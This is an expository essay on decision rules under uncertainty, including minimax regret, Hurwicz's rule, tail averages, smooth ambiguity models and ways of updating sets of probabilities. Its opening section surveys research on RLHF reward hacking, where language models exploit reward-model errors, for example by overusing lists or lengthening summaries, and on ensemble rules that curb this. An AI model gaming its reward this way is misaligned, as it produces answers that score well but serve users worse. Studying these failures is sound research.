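Language models have provided a fairly direct test of the two rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. After enough training, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Several reward models can be treated as rival hypotheses about what people want.

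Suppose one of five reward models mistakenly gives a bad answer 10 while the others give it 0, and all five give a good answer 1. The bad answer ranks higher by the mean score (2 against 1), but the good answer ranks higher by the minimum (1 against 0). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) noted that using the minimum should prevent overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

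In these experiments the minimum across models is taken for each answer separately, which is more pessimistic than applying the worst-case rule to whole policies. If one model scores a policy's two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 1, the policy averages 0.5 under both models, but the minimum for each answer is 0.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained five much smaller models on its preferences, with the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then compared the mean of the five models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

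When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. With noise, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and penalty rules did not. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it noticeably lowered quality.

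Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models for each task, so that they could compare groups of five that shared their pretraining with groups that did not. The table shows how often the selected answer beat an ordinary answer from the original model, according to a larger reward model. It covers reward models with 3 billion parameters and selection from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

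| Reward models | Rule | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, same pretraining | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, same pretraining | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five, different pretraining | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat a single model but lost to the mean in every comparison here. With the smallest reward models and different pretraining, however, it was slightly ahead of the mean on summaries, at 72.7% against 72.1%. Together with the results of Coste and colleagues, this suggests that the minimum is most useful when individual models are noisy and their errors differ.

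Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into the problem seen with the tax on H1. Preferences between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a given question without changing its predictions. Suppose model A gives two answers 3 and 1, and model B gives them 0 and 1. The second answer ranks higher by the minimum, 1 to 0. If B adds 10 to both scores, the first ranks higher, 3 to 1. The first answer has the higher mean in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

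No rule helped with the mistakes that all five models shared. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human data, but around 50% of the model's answers after training with an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. These runs used the mean, but the minimum would have made little difference because every member of the ensemble rewarded the same features.

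### Results from 2025 and 2026

Coste and colleagues asked whether their results would hold if people kept supplying new preferences during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training, with new preference data and a new reward model in each. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was hardly better than using the latest one. Both the mean and the minimum did considerably better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with reward models of 70 million. With the larger models, both came close by the fourth round to the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the data so far.

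Afrin and Shihab compared the rules with five judges and 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The minimum selected a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9, although 44 problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the mean is far too small to favour either.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are opposite limits of a single formula. They say the minimum does worse with small or correlated ensembles because it discards every score except the lowest. Researchers still use worst-case methods. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single cautious reward model through a game against the policy, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization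 without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a minimum over several learned rewards.

More varied judges can still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different families. Accuracy on maths problems rose at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. The experiment didn't test using the lowest of the four scores, which would have helped only if at least one model had scored the bad answers low.

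Some shared errors come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in their values, even with the same preference data. Combining language model families may therefore cancel some biases. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of judge.

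Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the set. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small number of trusted examples to measure the judges' common mistakes and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. Their results also give a reason not to choose the minimum or the mean in advance, since the better way to combine the votes depends on whether most judges share an error or it is concentrated in a smaller group.

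## Which rules lie between the average and the worst case?

Several rules can pick Middle, the compromise that neither the mixture nor the worst-case rule picks in the table. Two of them use no weights, while the rest use weights but give more influence to the hypotheses where an action does badly. Most have a parameter that sets how cautious they are.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest:

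largest regret of a = max_h [max_b V_h(b) − V_h(a)]

Minimax regret picks Middle from the table. It ignores losses that no action can avoid, such as the tax on H1, and this is useful to planners. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) consider how much electricity generating capacity to build in the UK when nobody knows whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. Under the worst-case rule, the cost of the hydrogen network would affect the choice even though it has nothing to do with generating capacity. They also tested both rules on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The expected cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. The best possible rule for these problems, which is to choose the option with the lowest average cost across the two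 scenarios, gives 0.325.

The drawback is that regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose someone adds an action called Gamble to the table.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | Largest regret without Gamble | Largest regret with Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 6 | −20 | 22 | 32 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Gamble | −10 | −10 | 12 | – | 20 |

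Adding Gamble moves the rule's choice from Middle to Safe, even though Gamble itself isn't chosen, because Gamble's 12 under H3 raises the regret of every other action there. Adding an action worth 33, −60 and −60 instead of Gamble would move the choice to Bold. Anderson and Zachary prove that any action that is strictly the best under some hypothesis can become the minimax regret choice in this way. The rule therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option that isn't chosen shouldn't change the choice among the rest.

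This matters when the people who propose the options have an interest in the result. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner selects projects X and Y if those are the only candidates, but selects only Y if project Z is also a candidate. A rival of the firm behind X could exploit this by proposing Z.

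An added action can change the choice among the others only if it is strictly the best under some hypothesis. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this property as an axiom for a version of minimax regret that is consistent over time. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of independence to identify when a person perceives ambiguity. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three actions, a rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets satisfies independence only if it is equivalent to averaging with some set of weights.

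*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) restores the hypotheses' weights. It scales them so that the largest is 1, multiplies each regret by its hypothesis's weight, and then takes the maximum for each option. The scaled weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/6, so the largest weighted regret is 3.67 for Bold, 4 for Middle and 8 for Safe. The rule picks Bold, which has the smallest maximum, but would pick Middle if the weight of H3 rose from 0.1 to about 0.11. A given regret counts for less under an unlikely hypothesis than under a likely one, but the result still depends on the menu of options.

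### Weighing the best case against the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each action by a weighted average of its highest and lowest values. With α as the degree of optimism, the score is

α × highest value + (1 − α) × lowest value

Bold scores 30α − 20, Middle scores 1 + 5α and Safe scores 2. The rule picks Safe if α is below 0.2, Middle if α is between 0.2 and 0.84, and Bold if α is above 0.84. At α = 0, the rule is the worst-case rule.

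Hurwicz's rule needs no weights on the hypotheses and is less pessimistic than the worst-case rule, but it ignores everything between the two extremes. If Bold's value under H2 fell from 6 to −20, its score wouldn't change. The rule is also more open to manipulation through bad hypotheses than the worst-case rule, because an added hypothesis can change the choice by giving an option either a very high or a very low value. Adding a hypothesis under which Bold earns 1,000 would make the rule pick Bold for any α above about 0.02, however implausible the hypothesis is.

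### Dropping unlikely hypotheses or averaging the worst ones

If rough weights are available, an obvious remedy for bad hypotheses is to drop the unlikely ones. Trimming selects hypotheses from most to least probable until their total weight exceeds a threshold β, then applies the worst-case rule to those. It keeps only H1 if β is below 0.6, H1 and H2 if β is at least 0.6 but below 0.9, and H1, H2 and H3 if β is 0.9 or higher. The choice is therefore Bold when β is below 0.9 and Safe otherwise, and no value of β gives Middle.

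Trimming protects well against a very unlikely hypothesis such as H4, which had a weight of 0.001. But H3 either has no effect on the choice or determines it completely, and a small change in its weight can switch between the two. With β = 0.85, trimming picks Bold if H3 has a weight of 0.149 and Safe if it has a weight of 0.151.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the hypotheses. Suppose we split H1 into twelve versions with the same payoffs and a weight of 0.05 each. H3 is now the second most probable hypothesis, after H2, and trimming with β = 0.5 picks Safe instead of Bold. Neither the mixture nor the worst-case rule would react to this split. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a related method that drops hypotheses whose relative likelihood is below a threshold, and Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". (Trimming has theorems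 of its own for agents that learn, which depend on how the weights change with evidence.)

The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk or CVaR, uses the same weights but averages only the worst hypotheses for each action, those that together make up a fraction τ of the total weight. If necessary, it counts only part of the last hypothesis's weight. With τ = 0.2, the tail for Bold contains H3's full weight of 0.1 and another 0.1 from H2, so Bold's score is (0.1 × (−20) + 0.1 × 6)/0.2 = −7.

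| Fraction averaged (τ) | Bold | Middle | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.33 | 5.11 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 2 |

The rule picks Safe until τ reaches about 0.13, Middle from there to 0.85, and then Bold. Unlike trimming, it changes the scores gradually as τ or the weights change, and splitting H1 into identical versions has no effect. It also reduces the effect of a bad hypothesis. H4 lowers Safe's worst-case score by 52, but with τ = 0.2 it lowers Safe's tail average by only 0.26. This protection weakens as τ shrinks, and a low enough value can still dominate the score.

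The tail average is also a lower expectation. Its credal set contains every weighting that gives no hypothesis more than 1/τ times its original weight, so with τ = 0.2, H3's weight can rise to at most 0.5. Like the ε-contaminated priors described earlier, this set limits how much weight the worst hypothesis can have.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a restriction that requires less information. A planner often can't give probabilities but can say that an extreme scenario is no more likely than the ordinary one it exaggerates. Suppose we know only that H3 is no more likely than H2. The lowest averages are then −7 for Bold, 3 for Middle and 2 for Safe, with H2 and H3 each weighted 1/2. This comparison alone moves the choice from Safe to Middle. Anderson and Zachary also want such restrictions because, if a plan consists of n quantities that can vary continuously, then under fairly general conditions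 at most n + 1 scenarios determine the worst-case choice. A planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up relying on a few scenarios chosen just as arbitrarily.

### Penalising variation between hypotheses

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep all the weights and all the values, but transform each value before averaging:

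score of a = Σ_h w_h · φ(V_h(a))

If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks actions as the mixture does. If φ is concave, so that it rises ever more slowly, a loss under one hypothesis counts for more than an equal gain under another. One such function is φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), where a smaller θ means more caution. With θ = 10, Bold's values of 10, 6 and −20 become −0.37, −0.55 and −7.39. The weighted average is −1.12 for Bold, −0.60 for Middle and −0.82 for Safe, so the rule picks Middle.

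To put these scores back into ordinary units, we can ask which certain payoff has the same score:

certain equivalent of a = −θ ln Σ_h w_h e^(−V_h(a)/θ)

This gives −1.17 for Bold, 5.08 for Middle and 2 for Safe. The choice is Bold if θ is above about 70, Middle if it is between about 0.43 and 70, and Safe if it is below about 0.43. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the worst-case rule is the limit of their model as aversion to ambiguity grows without bound. They also show that, apart from straight lines, only exponential functions ensure that adding the same amount to every value in the table leaves the ranking unchanged.

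Adding an amount under only one hypothesis, however, can change the choice. If H1 brings a tax of 30 whatever the person does, the exponential rule with θ = 10 switches from Middle to Bold. This smooth rule avoids the sudden jumps of the worst-case rule, but an unavoidable loss can still affect the choice.

Another question is whether it is rational to treat the two layers of probability differently. Hill asks why someone with exact weights on the hypotheses shouldn't just combine them into a single probability for each outcome and take the average. Klibanoff and colleagues answer with the example of a manager consulting experts. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but regard this as a much less informed guess than a 20% chance of winning a known lottery. Marinacci similarly replies that people may reasonably have different attitudes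 to randomness in the world and to their own ignorance of how it works.

This reply is fairly persuasive when a person's weights are rough guesses and weaker when they trust those weights, but the formula uses the same weights in either case. Hill imagines scientists who are confident in a distribution over models, and others who are not but give the same distribution when pressed. A policy maker using the smooth rule must make the same decision in both cases, although the second group's advice seems to call for more caution.

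The rule is also hard to test, because its original axioms include preferences over bets on which hypothesis is true, and such bets may be impossible to settle. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derive the rule from preferences over ordinary acts, for a decision maker who believes that enough data would reveal the true model.

### Charging for distance from a reference model

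Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached the exponential formula by a different route. Their decision maker has a best guess, called the reference model, but doesn't fully trust it. They imagine an opponent who may replace it with any other model but pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. If the table's weights w are the reference model and p is the opponent's weighting, an action's score is

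min_p [Σ_h p_h V_h(a) + θ R(p‖w)], where R(p‖w) = Σ_h p_h ln(p_h/w_h)

R is the relative entropy, which is zero when p = w and positive otherwise. Economists call preferences of this form multiplier preferences. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets θ as the degree of trust in the reference model. As θ grows, the penalty for moving away from w increases and the score approaches the mixture's.

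The minimum has an exact solution. Let Z = Σ_h w_h e^(−V_h(a)/θ), and define a new weighting p* by

p*_h = w_h e^(−V_h(a)/θ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V_h(a) = −θ ln(p*_h/w_h) − θ ln Z. If we substitute this into the expression inside the minimum, the terms with w_h cancel and leave

θ R(p‖p*) − θ ln Z

The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p*. The opponent therefore picks p*, and the score is −θ ln Z, which is the certain equivalent from the smooth rule. With θ = 10, the opponent raises H3's weight from 0.1 to 0.66 when the person plays Bold. Bold's average under the new weighting is −10.30 and the penalty is 9.13, for a total of −1.17, as before. When the person plays Middle, the opponent raises H3's weight only to 0.15, because Middle does much less badly than Bold under H3.

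Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow any suitable penalty c(p) in place of θR(p‖w):

score of a = min_p [Σ_h p_h V_h(a) + c(p)]

The variational rule becomes Γ-maximin when the penalty c is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it. The tail average and ε-contamination both take the minimum over a credal set, so they are variational too. The general form can treat some weightings as less plausible without excluding them, but it doesn't determine what the penalty should be.

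Strzalecki points out that if a person's choices all involve one kind of uncertainty, the exponential form is equivalent to ordinary expected utility with greater aversion to risk. An observer can't tell from those choices whether the person distrusts the model or just dislikes risk. The observer can tell the two apart only by comparing them with the person's choices on bets whose odds are known.

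### Larger sets when more is at stake

The rules so far use one level of caution for every decision. Hill proposes using a larger credal set when the stakes are higher, on the principle that the more important the decision, the more confidence a person should need in a belief before relying on it. In Hill's model, the person has a series of nested credal sets. The small ones contain all the judgements the person is inclined to make, including hesitant ones, while the large ones reflect only judgements the person is very sure of. A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each level of stakes, and the person can then apply Γ-maximin or another rule to that set.

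Suppose a person's best guess for the weight of H3 is 0.1. They are fairly confident that it is between 0.05 and 0.2, but they can't rule out any weighting with certainty. Both the best guess and the weightings in the narrower range make H1 twice as likely as H2. If the table is in dollars, the person might use the best guess and choose Bold. If it is in thousands of dollars, they might use the range from 0.05 to 0.2 and choose Middle. If it is in millions, they might use the full set of weightings and choose Safe.

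Hill shows that a person whose caution varies with the stakes in this way still can't fall victim to a Dutch book. One drawback is that the advice depends on what counts as a single decision. Someone who judges each bet separately might accept a thousand small bets, one after another, but refuse a single large bet equivalent to all of them. Versions of the model differ on whether stakes are assigned to each option or to the choice as a whole.

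### Who decides how cautious to be?

One answer is that caution is a taste, like risk aversion, that people's choices can reveal. Strzalecki describes how to measure θ with Ellsberg's two urns. Suppose a bet pays 10 units of utility for drawing a red ball. The bet is worth 5 for the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. If a person with multiplier preferences considers red and black equally likely in the other urn, whose mix is unknown, but values the bet on it at only 3.80, their θ is 10.

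It isn't always possible to measure caution separately from belief. When the worst-case rule uses a credal set, a large set may mean that the person knows little or that they are very cautious. Klibanoff and colleagues designed their model to separate the two, with the weights representing beliefs and φ representing caution. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, find that the separation depends on the choice of φ. They compute the smallest set of probabilities such that the person prefers one act to another whenever every probability in the set favours it. This set doesn't change with the degree of caution if φ is exponential, but it does if φ is a power function. In an example with two equally weighted models, which give an event probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, raising the caution parameter from 2 to 3 widens the range from 0.30–0.70 to 0.27–0.73.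 An economist who uses the power function may therefore be wrong to attribute a change in behaviour entirely to caution.

Measurements of people's caution are also of limited help with public decisions, because how cautious someone is when betting on urns doesn't settle how cautious a government should be about floods. Hill proposes that experts rank their judgements by confidence, without having to say how much surer they are of one than another, and that the policy maker decide how much confidence a decision of a given importance requires. This seems the best of the arrangements discussed here because it leaves the value judgement to someone accountable for it, but it requires experts to report their confidence without letting their own caution affect the report.

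Data can also guide the choice of θ. Strzalecki mentions a method by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent that uses "detection error probabilities", the chance that a statistical test on the available data would mistake one model for another. If the test would almost certainly distinguish the opponent's model from the reference model, θ is too low. This is a reason to rule out extreme caution, but someone still has to decide what chance of error is large enough to matter.

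The parameter has a different meaning when the concern is that no hypothesis is true. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start with a set of models that have some scientific motivation and let the opponent move away from any of them at a price. In the version that uses relative entropy, the score of an action is

min_h [−λ ln E_h(e^(−payoff/λ))]

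where E_h is the expected value under hypothesis h. The exponential now applies to the outcomes within each hypothesis, and the minimum is over the hypotheses. A lower λ means more fear that the models are wrong. Suppose every hypothesis says that the earlier die, which pays 60 on a six and nothing otherwise, is fair. With λ = 100, the new rule values it at about 7.8 instead of 10, because the die may be loaded against the six, while a certain 10 is still worth 10.

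As λ grows without limit, the score becomes the ordinary worst-case score. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues conclude that someone who uses the worst-case rule is averse to uncertainty about which model is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong. This is surprising for a rule known for extreme caution, but it is consistent with the rule's guarantee, which holds only if the truth is in the set.

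Their rule gives some protection against errors that all the hypotheses share, but not against outcomes that the original model rules out, because any model that gives those outcomes positive probability has infinite relative entropy. If Safe pays exactly 2 under H1, H2 and H3, its score is 2 for every λ, even if it really pays −50.

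## How should a set of hypotheses be updated on evidence?

A Bayesian updates on evidence by conditioning, which means dropping the outcomes that the evidence rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Someone with a set of distributions can condition every member and then take the worst case over the results. This is the obvious method, but it can lead to odd choices. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, conclude that there is no single right way to update a set, because for some sets no update has all the properties people want.

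### News that makes a belief vaguer

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a horse runs a race whose result is independent of the toss. The horse's probability of winning, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. A truthful friend who has seen both results says only whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the horse won, or the coin landed tails and the horse lost.

P(match) = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

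P(heads | match) = ½q / ½ = q

P(heads | no match) = ½(1 − q) / ½ = 1 − q

Before the friend speaks, the probability of heads is 1/2 under every hypothesis. Afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the friend says. Statisticians call this widening "dilation".

Dilation is a reasonable description of what the person knows. After hearing "match", they know that the coin shows heads if and only if the horse won, so they can't be surer about the coin than about the horse. But dilation causes a problem when they use the worst-case rule to make decisions. Suppose they can have either a bet that pays 10 on heads or a certain 4. Under the rule, the bet is worth 5 before the message and 0 after it, so they switch from preferring the bet to preferring the 4, and they know in advance that either message will make them switch. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon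 in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

### A plan that the news overturns

A similar problem arose earlier with Ellsberg's urn. A person who would receive 10 for a yellow ball planned to bet on black, then switched to red after learning that the ball wasn't yellow. To compare the methods of updating, we can keep the same prizes and 30 red balls, but suppose the person knows that between 15 and 45 of the other 60 balls are black and the rest are yellow.

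The extreme urns are enough to find the lowest values:

| | 15 black, 45 yellow | 45 black, 15 yellow | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to bet on red | 8.33 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan to bet on black | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Red, after "not yellow" | 6.67 | 4 | 4 |
| Black, after "not yellow" | 3.33 | 6 | 3.33 |

The best plan is to bet on black. Once the person hears that the ball isn't yellow and conditions each urn on this, red looks better. (If they could randomise, they would toss a fair coin between the two bets, which also departs from the plan.) This is time inconsistency, where the best plan beforehand differs from the best choice afterwards even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

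The plan to bet on black is safe because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. After the news, the yellow balls no longer count, so an urn with few black balls becomes the worst case for black.

Conditioning each urn separately also ignores how probable the evidence was under each one. "Not yellow" had a probability of 5/6 for the urn with 45 black balls and only 1/2 for the urn with 15. An example from Grünwald and Halpern, with numbers added, shows how much accuracy this can lose. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on 99% of the time, and a bell then rings 99% of the time when the lamp is on and 1% of the time when it is off. The other hypothesis swaps "on" and "off" throughout. Someone who always predicts that the bell will ring is right about 98% of the time under either hypothesis. But if they see that the lamp is on and condition both hypotheses, the probability of a ring is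 either 0.99 or 0.01. Under the worst-case rule, they then toss a coin and are right only half the time, because they have ignored that a lit lamp is 99 times as probable under the first hypothesis.

### An adversary who moves before or after the news

Grünwald and Halpern explain time inconsistency by imagining a game against an adversarial bookie who picks the distribution from the set. If the bookie must pick before the evidence arrives, the person does best to stick to the plan that was best beforehand. If the bookie picks after seeing the evidence, the person does best to condition every distribution on it and choose the action with the best worst case. On this account there is no real inconsistency, because these are two different games, and a person who plans for the first and then conditions has switched to the second.

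This helps decide which answer is right in a given case. Nobody can refill Ellsberg's urn after the draw, so the first game describes it better, and the person should bet on black. The second game applies when the world can react to what the person has learned, such as in a market where rivals see the same announcement.

Grünwald and Halpern also prove that the best plan can ignore the news if, for every probability that the set allows for the quantity of interest, some member of the set gives that probability and makes the news irrelevant to the quantity. The example of the coin and the horse meets this condition because every hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2, and at q = 1/2 the friend's message is irrelevant to the coin. The person can therefore ignore the message and keep the bet on heads.

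Grünwald and Halpern reach the same advice for this kind of case by a different standard, calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance, and likewise for every other forecast. Someone who conditions on the friend's message always ends up with the range from 0 to 1, but the coin lands heads on half of those occasions, so the range is needlessly wide. For convex sets, Grünwald and Halpern prove that the possible messages can always be grouped so that conditioning on the group, rather than on the exact message, gives calibrated ranges that no other calibrated method can narrow. For the coin, both messages belong in one group, so conditioning on the group means ignoring the message.

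Sometimes neither conditioning on the evidence nor ignoring it is best. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors, always one without the car, and offers a switch. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the others, and nobody knows how he chooses. Suppose switching carries a very small penalty.

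- Always switching wins with probability 2/3, however the host chooses, and is the best plan.
- Someone who ignores which door the host opened thinks all three doors are equally likely and sticks, to avoid the cost. This wins with probability 1/3.
- Someone who conditions finds that the original door has a probability between 0 and 1/2. In the worst case, switching wins no more often than sticking. The small cost then leads them to switch only about half the time, which wins with probability about 1/2.

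Conditioning goes wrong because it uses a different worst-case host for each door that might be opened. If the host always opens door 2 when he can, switching wins only half the time after he opens door 2, but if he opens door 3, the car is certainly behind door 2. No single host can make switching a poor choice in both cases.

### Sets that allow the worst case at every step

One way to avoid time inconsistency is to use only sets that Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call rectangular. A set is rectangular if one can take the probability of each piece of news from one member and the probabilities that follow each piece of news from others, and the combined distribution is still in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that if a person's preferences satisfy versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage, they are consistent over time exactly when the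 set is rectangular and the person updates it by conditioning every member. Grünwald and Halpern show that, for a rectangular set and any losses, a choice that is best after conditioning was also part of a best plan made before the news.

The urn's set isn't rectangular, but it can be enlarged until it is. The probability of "not yellow" runs from 1/2 to 5/6, and the values after that news are the ones in the table, so we can work backwards. Betting on red is worth at least 4 after "not yellow", and a yellow ball is worth 10. The worst case gives "not yellow" its highest probability:

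red: 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 10 = 5

black: 5/6 × 3.33 + 1/6 × 10 = 4.44

The person now plans to bet on red and still wants to after the news. But they are consistent only because they gave up a plan that guaranteed 6.67 for one that guarantees 5. The enlarged set combines the high chance of "not yellow" from one urn with the high share of red from the other, so it includes an urn with 50 red balls, although the person knows there are 30.

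Epstein and Schneider use this urn, with other colours, to show that consistency over time may be a problem in some settings. Elsewhere, they defend rectangular sets by arguing that the set behind a person's preferences need not be the set of models they think possible. It may also include the effects of reasoning backwards from later choices. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it means the person is cautious about urns they know don't exist.

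The same effect occurs with repeated flips of a coin. Suppose its probability of heads is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet pays 10 if two flips differ. The lowest value of the bet is 10 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The rectangular version of the set also allows the probability of heads to be 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, so the lowest value falls to 4. When someone knows only a range for each step, and the true probability may change between steps, the set that describes their knowledge is already rectangular, so nothing has to be added to it. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in some interval at each step. Robust Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, usually rely on an assumption of this kind.

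Rectangularity also depends on what the person expects to learn. The original set for the urn is rectangular for someone who will learn whether the ball is red, because every member gives red the same probability. Someone who doesn't know what kind of evidence they will get can't tell which enlarged set to use.

### Dropping hypotheses that predicted the news badly

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different repair, which keeps only the hypotheses that gave the news the highest probability and then conditions those on the news. In the urn example, only the hypothesis with 45 black balls remains. After "not yellow", a bet on red is worth 4 and a bet on black is worth 6, so the person bets on black as planned. In the lamp and bell example, the rule keeps the right hypothesis whether the lamp is on or off, and the person always predicts a ring.

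Keeping only the best-fitting hypothesis can exclude a serious danger over a small difference in fit. Epstein and Schneider's later method, mentioned above under trimming, keeps every hypothesis whose likelihood is at least a set fraction of the highest. In the urn example, black remains the better bet as long as every remaining hypothesis has more than 20 black balls. An urn with 20 black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 50/90, which is two-thirds of the highest likelihood, 75/90. Black is therefore the better bet if the threshold is above two-thirds, and red is better if it is below, but nothing about the urn determines which threshold to use.

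The order of events can matter too. Suppose the person draws from the urn twice, with replacement, and keeps only the best hypothesis after each draw. The first ball isn't yellow, so they discard the urn with 15 black balls. The second ball is yellow. The two draws together have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 under the discarded urn and 5/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.14 under the one they kept. The person can avoid this mistake by reassessing every hypothesis against the full record after each draw, but then they have to remember the ones they dropped.

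No threshold helps in the coin and horse example. Every value of q gives "match" a probability of exactly 1/2, so all the hypotheses remain and the range still widens to the whole interval.

*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* develops a version of maximum likelihood updating for people who act on one "benchmark" prior but regard others as plausible. When they get new evidence, they move the benchmark towards the plausible priors that gave it the highest probability, keeping their behaviour as consistent over time as possible, and then apply Bayes' rule. The model is meant to fit common biases in how people reason about probability, so it supports the idea more as a description of how people update than as advice on how to update.

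### Carrying the value of what did not happen

The infra-Bayesian update keeps all the hypotheses and records two more things about each: how probable it made the news, and how well the person's plan would have done under it if the news had been different. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, each hypothesis becomes a pair (m, b). Here m(x) is the weight of outcome x, and b is a number called the offset. If an action pays f(x) in outcome x, its score is

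min over all pairs of [Σ_x m(x) f(x) + b]

At the start, every m is an ordinary probability distribution and every b is 0, so this is the familiar worst-case score. Let g(x) be what the person's plan would have paid in an outcome x that the news has now ruled out. The update is:

new m(x) = m(x) if x fits the news, and 0 if it doesn't

new b = b + Σ m(x) g(x), summed over the outcomes that don't fit the news

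The weights no longer sum to 1, and this is how the pair records the probability that the hypothesis gave the news. In the urn, a yellow ball would have paid 10, so "not yellow" has these effects:

| | Weight of red | Weight of black | Offset | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 black balls | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5 | 8.33 | 6.67 |
| 45 black balls | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.67 | 5 | 6.67 |

The lowest values are 5 for red and 6.67 for black, so the person bets on black. These are the same as the lowest values for the two plans before the news because, under each hypothesis, the two parts of the score add up to the expected value of the whole plan. The first part is what the action earns if the news is true, and the offset is what the plan earns otherwise. The ranking therefore can't change.

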